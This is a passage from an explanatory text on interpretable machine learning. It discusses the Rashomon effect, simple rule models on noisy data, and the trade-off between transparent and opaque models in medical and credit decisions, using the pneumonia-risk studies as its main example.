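The last of these rules has a single condition. Someone who had found only the most accurate rule might not have suspected that such a simple one would be almost as accurate.

Suppose the signs were more reliable, so that 95 of the 100 plants with a wet month and mould had blight, and only 5 of those with spots alone. "At least two signs" would then be right 86.3% of the time and "spots" only 63.8%. No other rule would come within a percentage point of the best. Noise in the data can therefore make a simple model competitive, because it limits how much accuracy a more complicated one can gain.

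Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr developed this argument in 2022. They proposed that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model, and that training several different kinds of model can give a hint of whether the set is large. If they all perform about equally well, it is probably worth looking for a simple one. On this view, the close scores in the comparisons of the 1990s were a sign that readable models could compete. In 2023 Semenova and others added theoretical and experimental evidence that noisier data tend to give larger Rashomon sets. This could help explain why short rules predict arrests well, since arrests depend on many things that aren't recorded.

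A large set may still contain no model that people would find simple, and even if it does contain one, finding it can be hard. In 2025 Varun Babbar and colleagues published SPLIT, a method for building decision trees. It searches thoroughly for the tests near the top of the tree and chooses the ones near the bottom greedily, as ID3 does. SPLIT was orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods that guarantee the best tree, with almost no loss of accuracy. A version of it can list many near-best trees. The 2025 comparison of additive models by Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues supports Rudin's view for tabular data.

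A transparent model's advantage over an equally accurate one can also shrink as the number of features grows. Caruana and colleagues used their additive method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, with 3,956 features for each patient. Its AUC was 0.783, against 0.784 for boosted trees. Each curve in the model was still readable, but the model had more than 4,000 terms, and hardly anyone would read them all. The researchers instead looked at how the terms contributed to predictions for individual patients.

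The Rashomon effect is a problem for people who want rules to give them knowledge. In the bean example, the rules "at least two signs" and "spots" give different answers for a quarter of the plants, although their accuracy differs by only one point. A grower who chose "spots" because it is shorter should not conclude that mould has nothing to do with blight.

Pedro Domingos made a related distinction in a 1999 paper on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. He accepted that if two models will be equally accurate on new cases, people should prefer the simpler one, because simplicity is desirable in itself. He rejected the idea that if two models fit their training examples equally well, the simpler one will probably be more accurate on new cases. Part of his evidence was boosting, in which adding more trees often keeps reducing errors on new cases even after the model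 fits every training example. Someone unsure which of two models will predict better therefore has to test both rather than assume the simpler one will.

### Tie-breaker or requirement

Rudin's paper makes two proposals for decisions with serious consequences. The stronger one is that nobody should use an opaque model if a readable model performs equally well. This would make the tie-breaker mandatory without requiring anyone to give up accuracy. The weaker one is that organisations that introduce an opaque model should have to report how accurate readable models are on the same problem.

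A requirement for transparency goes further, because it applies even when the opaque model is more accurate. The pneumonia team imposed one on itself when it ruled out the neural networks. Some laws impose a narrower requirement. In the United States, for example, a person who is refused credit has a right to the specific reasons. A lender can try to meet that duty without a readable model, by using a separate method to find reasons for an opaque model's decisions, but those reasons may not be the real ones.

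Requiring a transparent model can mean giving up accuracy. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, compared 11 models on new records that included patients treated at home, and a neural network did best. They argued that because the disease is so common, even small improvements in prediction are likely to bring significant benefits, so people should seek the most accurate model possible. They estimated that the United States has about 4.1 million cases a year, so a model that made the right decision for one more patient in a thousand would help about 4,100 people. Caruana co-wrote both this paper and the later one in favour of readable models.

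Both arguments can be right, because they concern different risks. Suppose an opaque model would wrongly send home 10 patients a year at some hospital, and a readable one 14. Suppose there is also a chance, p, that the opaque model has a hidden flaw like the asthma pattern, which would harm 40 more patients in the first year and which the team would have caught in a readable model's rules. Choosing the readable model would then prevent harm to 40p patients on average that year. If p is more than 10%, that exceeds the four extra patients the readable model would wrongly send home.

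The numbers are invented, but they help show where people disagree. Someone who follows London can reduce p with a careful trial, and someone with an opaque model can reduce it by testing the model on each finding. The readable model's advantage also shrinks if its rules are so long that nobody would notice the flaw. If the hospital later finds and repairs the flaw anyway, reading the rules helps only once, while the loss of accuracy continues every year. However, the pneumonia team had just found one serious flaw in its data without looking for it, which was a good reason to think there might be more.

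The amount of accuracy lost by choosing a transparent model also changes as methods improve. In the 1990s, the team gave up some accuracy when it chose logistic regression. By 2015, an additive model on the same patients was as accurate as the best networks of the 1990s, according to Caruana, and doctors could inspect and edit it. A hospital that had accepted the trade-off as permanent would have had no reason to look for such a model. This is a good argument for Rudin's weaker proposal, since an organisation that never tries a readable model cannot know how much accuracy, if any, it would lose.
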